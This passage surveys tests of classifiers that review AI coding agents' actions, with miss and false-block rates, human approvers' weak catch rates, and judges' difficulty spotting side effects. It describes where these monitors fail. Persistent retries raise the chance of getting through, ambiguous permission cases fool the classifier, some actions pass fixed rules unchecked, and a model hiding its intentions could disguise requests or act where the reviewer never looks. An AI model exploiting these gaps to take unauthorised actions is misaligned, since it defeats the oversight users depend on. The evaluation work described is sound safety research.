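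Anthropic also tried a version that received only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest unauthorised actions of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages are therefore useful evidence, even though they sometimes lead the classifier to make mistakes. Removing them has a drawback, as giving up fragile patterns does for image networks.

Several later tests are harder to compare because they used different kinds of danger:

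- In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports showing one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers. It also reports results on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.
- Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested OpenAI's equivalent system. It reviews only actions that would take the agent outside a restricted part of the computer.
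- Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran an independent stress test of Anthropic's classifier. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results.

| Test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | – | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | – | 11% |
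| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after improvements | – | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic unauthorised actions | 0.9% of real requests | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic hijacking of the agent | – | 0.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous permission | 31.9% | 70.3% |

The figures from Ji and colleagues are much worse because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. This put their cases close to the true boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, where ordinary traffic rarely falls. The table counts only the 160 actions that reached the classifier. Across all 253 actions, the system missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones. The totals imply that fixed rules let 51 of the 115 missed actions through without sending them to the classifier, so those misses are failures of the rules rather than of a learned component.

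The classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, while the human testers missed 86.4% of the same commands. The share the testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the result suggests that people who approve long series of requests are a weak alternative to the classifier.

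Apollo's attacks tested whether improvements to a classifier carry over to new attacks. Anthropic saw some of the successful attacks and adjusted the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These results compare the two versions on the same attacks, so they don't show how the new version would do against a new search for attacks that fool it, and in Go that kind of search kept finding new ways to win.

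Judges also have trouble recognising harm after an agent has acted. Subramanian asked them to review 292 recordings of agents working on websites. The general models were good at noticing when an agent repeated itself needlessly, with F1 scores of 84% to 90% (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found). For unintended side effects, they scored only 27% to 34%. These scores are uncertain because the recordings contained 19 such cases, but a grader of plans would need to be good at detecting side effects.

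Like any filter, an action classifier protects less well against an agent that can keep trying. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Anthropic's system stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and tells the agent to look for a safer route instead of a way around the refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it received.

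These limits work best with an agent that is trying to help but has misjudged what it is allowed to do. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could disguise a harmful request or act where the reviewer never checks. OpenAI adds in its *Auto-review* documentation that mistakes are especially likely in "adversarial or unusual contexts".
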